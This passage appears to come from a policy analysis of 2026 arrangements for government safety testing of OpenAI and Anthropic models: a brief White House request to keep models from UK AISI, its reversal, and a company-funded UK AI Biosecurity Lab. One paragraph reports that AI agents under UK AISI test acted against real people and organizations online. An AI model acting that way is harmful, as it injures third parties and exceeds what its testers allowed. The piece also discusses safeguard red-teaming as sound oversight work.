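But this leverage belonged to the White House, and neither institute could count on it. The concern was cybersecurity, and no one has reported a similar request over a weak biological safeguard. OpenAI also had no public standard to meet before the preview could end. In July, Lehane complained mildly that the government was testing models before it had finished its framework for doing so, and asked for a "consistent and repeatable approach". A law that set out the tests, the deadlines and the grounds for delay would limit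 the government as well as the companies.

### The request to keep models from UK AISI

In September, the White House used the same kind of influence to restrict testing, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on September 24 and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the reports.

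A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That description doesn't fit the earlier record well. UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards for months in 2025 and tested GPT-5.6 before its launch. The policy may have been newer than the official suggested, or US testers may have finished testing GPT-5.6 before UK AISI received it.

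Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI. It announced that only a set of US organizations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad as soon as possible. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the request as the second blow to UK AISI in September. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company has said publicly which of these models, if any, it withheld from UK AISI. UK AISI published a study of GPT-6 Astra on September 28, but OpenAI had issued that model's system card more than three weeks earlier, so the study does not show that UK AISI had access before release.

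The request lasted only a few weeks. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The news comes from one newspaper's report. The reversal would allow companies to share their models but not require them to, and no one has announced that UK AISI received Mythos 5.1.

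Even a short interruption could have damaged a test like the one in 2025, which depended on months of attack and repair before release. If UK AISI had been forced to wait for an American review, it might have received a nearly finished product, with little time to attack it and even less to check the repairs. CAISI has a much smaller budget and would have struggled to replace UK AISI. UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The New York Times, and people with their experience would be hard to replace quickly.

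The US government has a legitimate interest in who receives a powerful model before its release, because a tester using models with lowered safeguards can cause harm by accident. In August, UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against real people and organizations on the internet. UK AISI responded by stopping a set of cyber tests on July 28, 2026, and cutting off internal access to the most capable models. It found no resulting harm, but admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as the models improved. The administration did not cite this incident as a reason for its request. If security had been the main concern, the administration could have set conditions for handling the models, and UK AISI could have met them.

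### The AI Biosecurity Lab and independence

The British government has since entered another partnership with the companies whose models it tests. On October 24, 2026, it announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, a non-profit that will use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will contribute £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million, as much as two-thirds of the total.

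Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the companies are contributing services rather than cash. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab can spend them only with the company that issued them, so it could come to depend on the companies' models more than it would if it received cash.

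The lab will not test the safeguards of commercial products, and the government says it will be independent. The same spending package includes £120 million for UK AISI, which is a separate body, so the companies are not paying the people who attack their safeguards.

The risk to independence is less direct. Suppose UK AISI finds a serious biological jailbreak in an OpenAI model shortly before launch, while the lab is using OpenAI's models for vaccine research. Ministers would have a reason to avoid a public dispute with the company. Everyone involved would know what the lab could lose, so OpenAI would not need to make any threats. The government already had a broader partnership with OpenAI, so the lab's use of its models adds to an existing conflict of interest.

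There is a reasonable case for accepting it. Researchers who want to use AI against disease need the best models, and only a few companies make them. Researchers at the lab may also need detailed answers that OpenAI's biological safeguards withhold from ordinary users, so the companies would have to grant them special access in any case. These researchers' experience could show where the safeguards block useful science, which red-teamers rarely learn.

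The government could reduce the conflict by publishing the terms of the commitments, especially whether a company can withdraw its credits early and whether it can review the lab's research before publication. It could also state that officials responsible for the lab have no say in what UK AISI tests or publishes. The October announcement covered none of this and named no director or start date.
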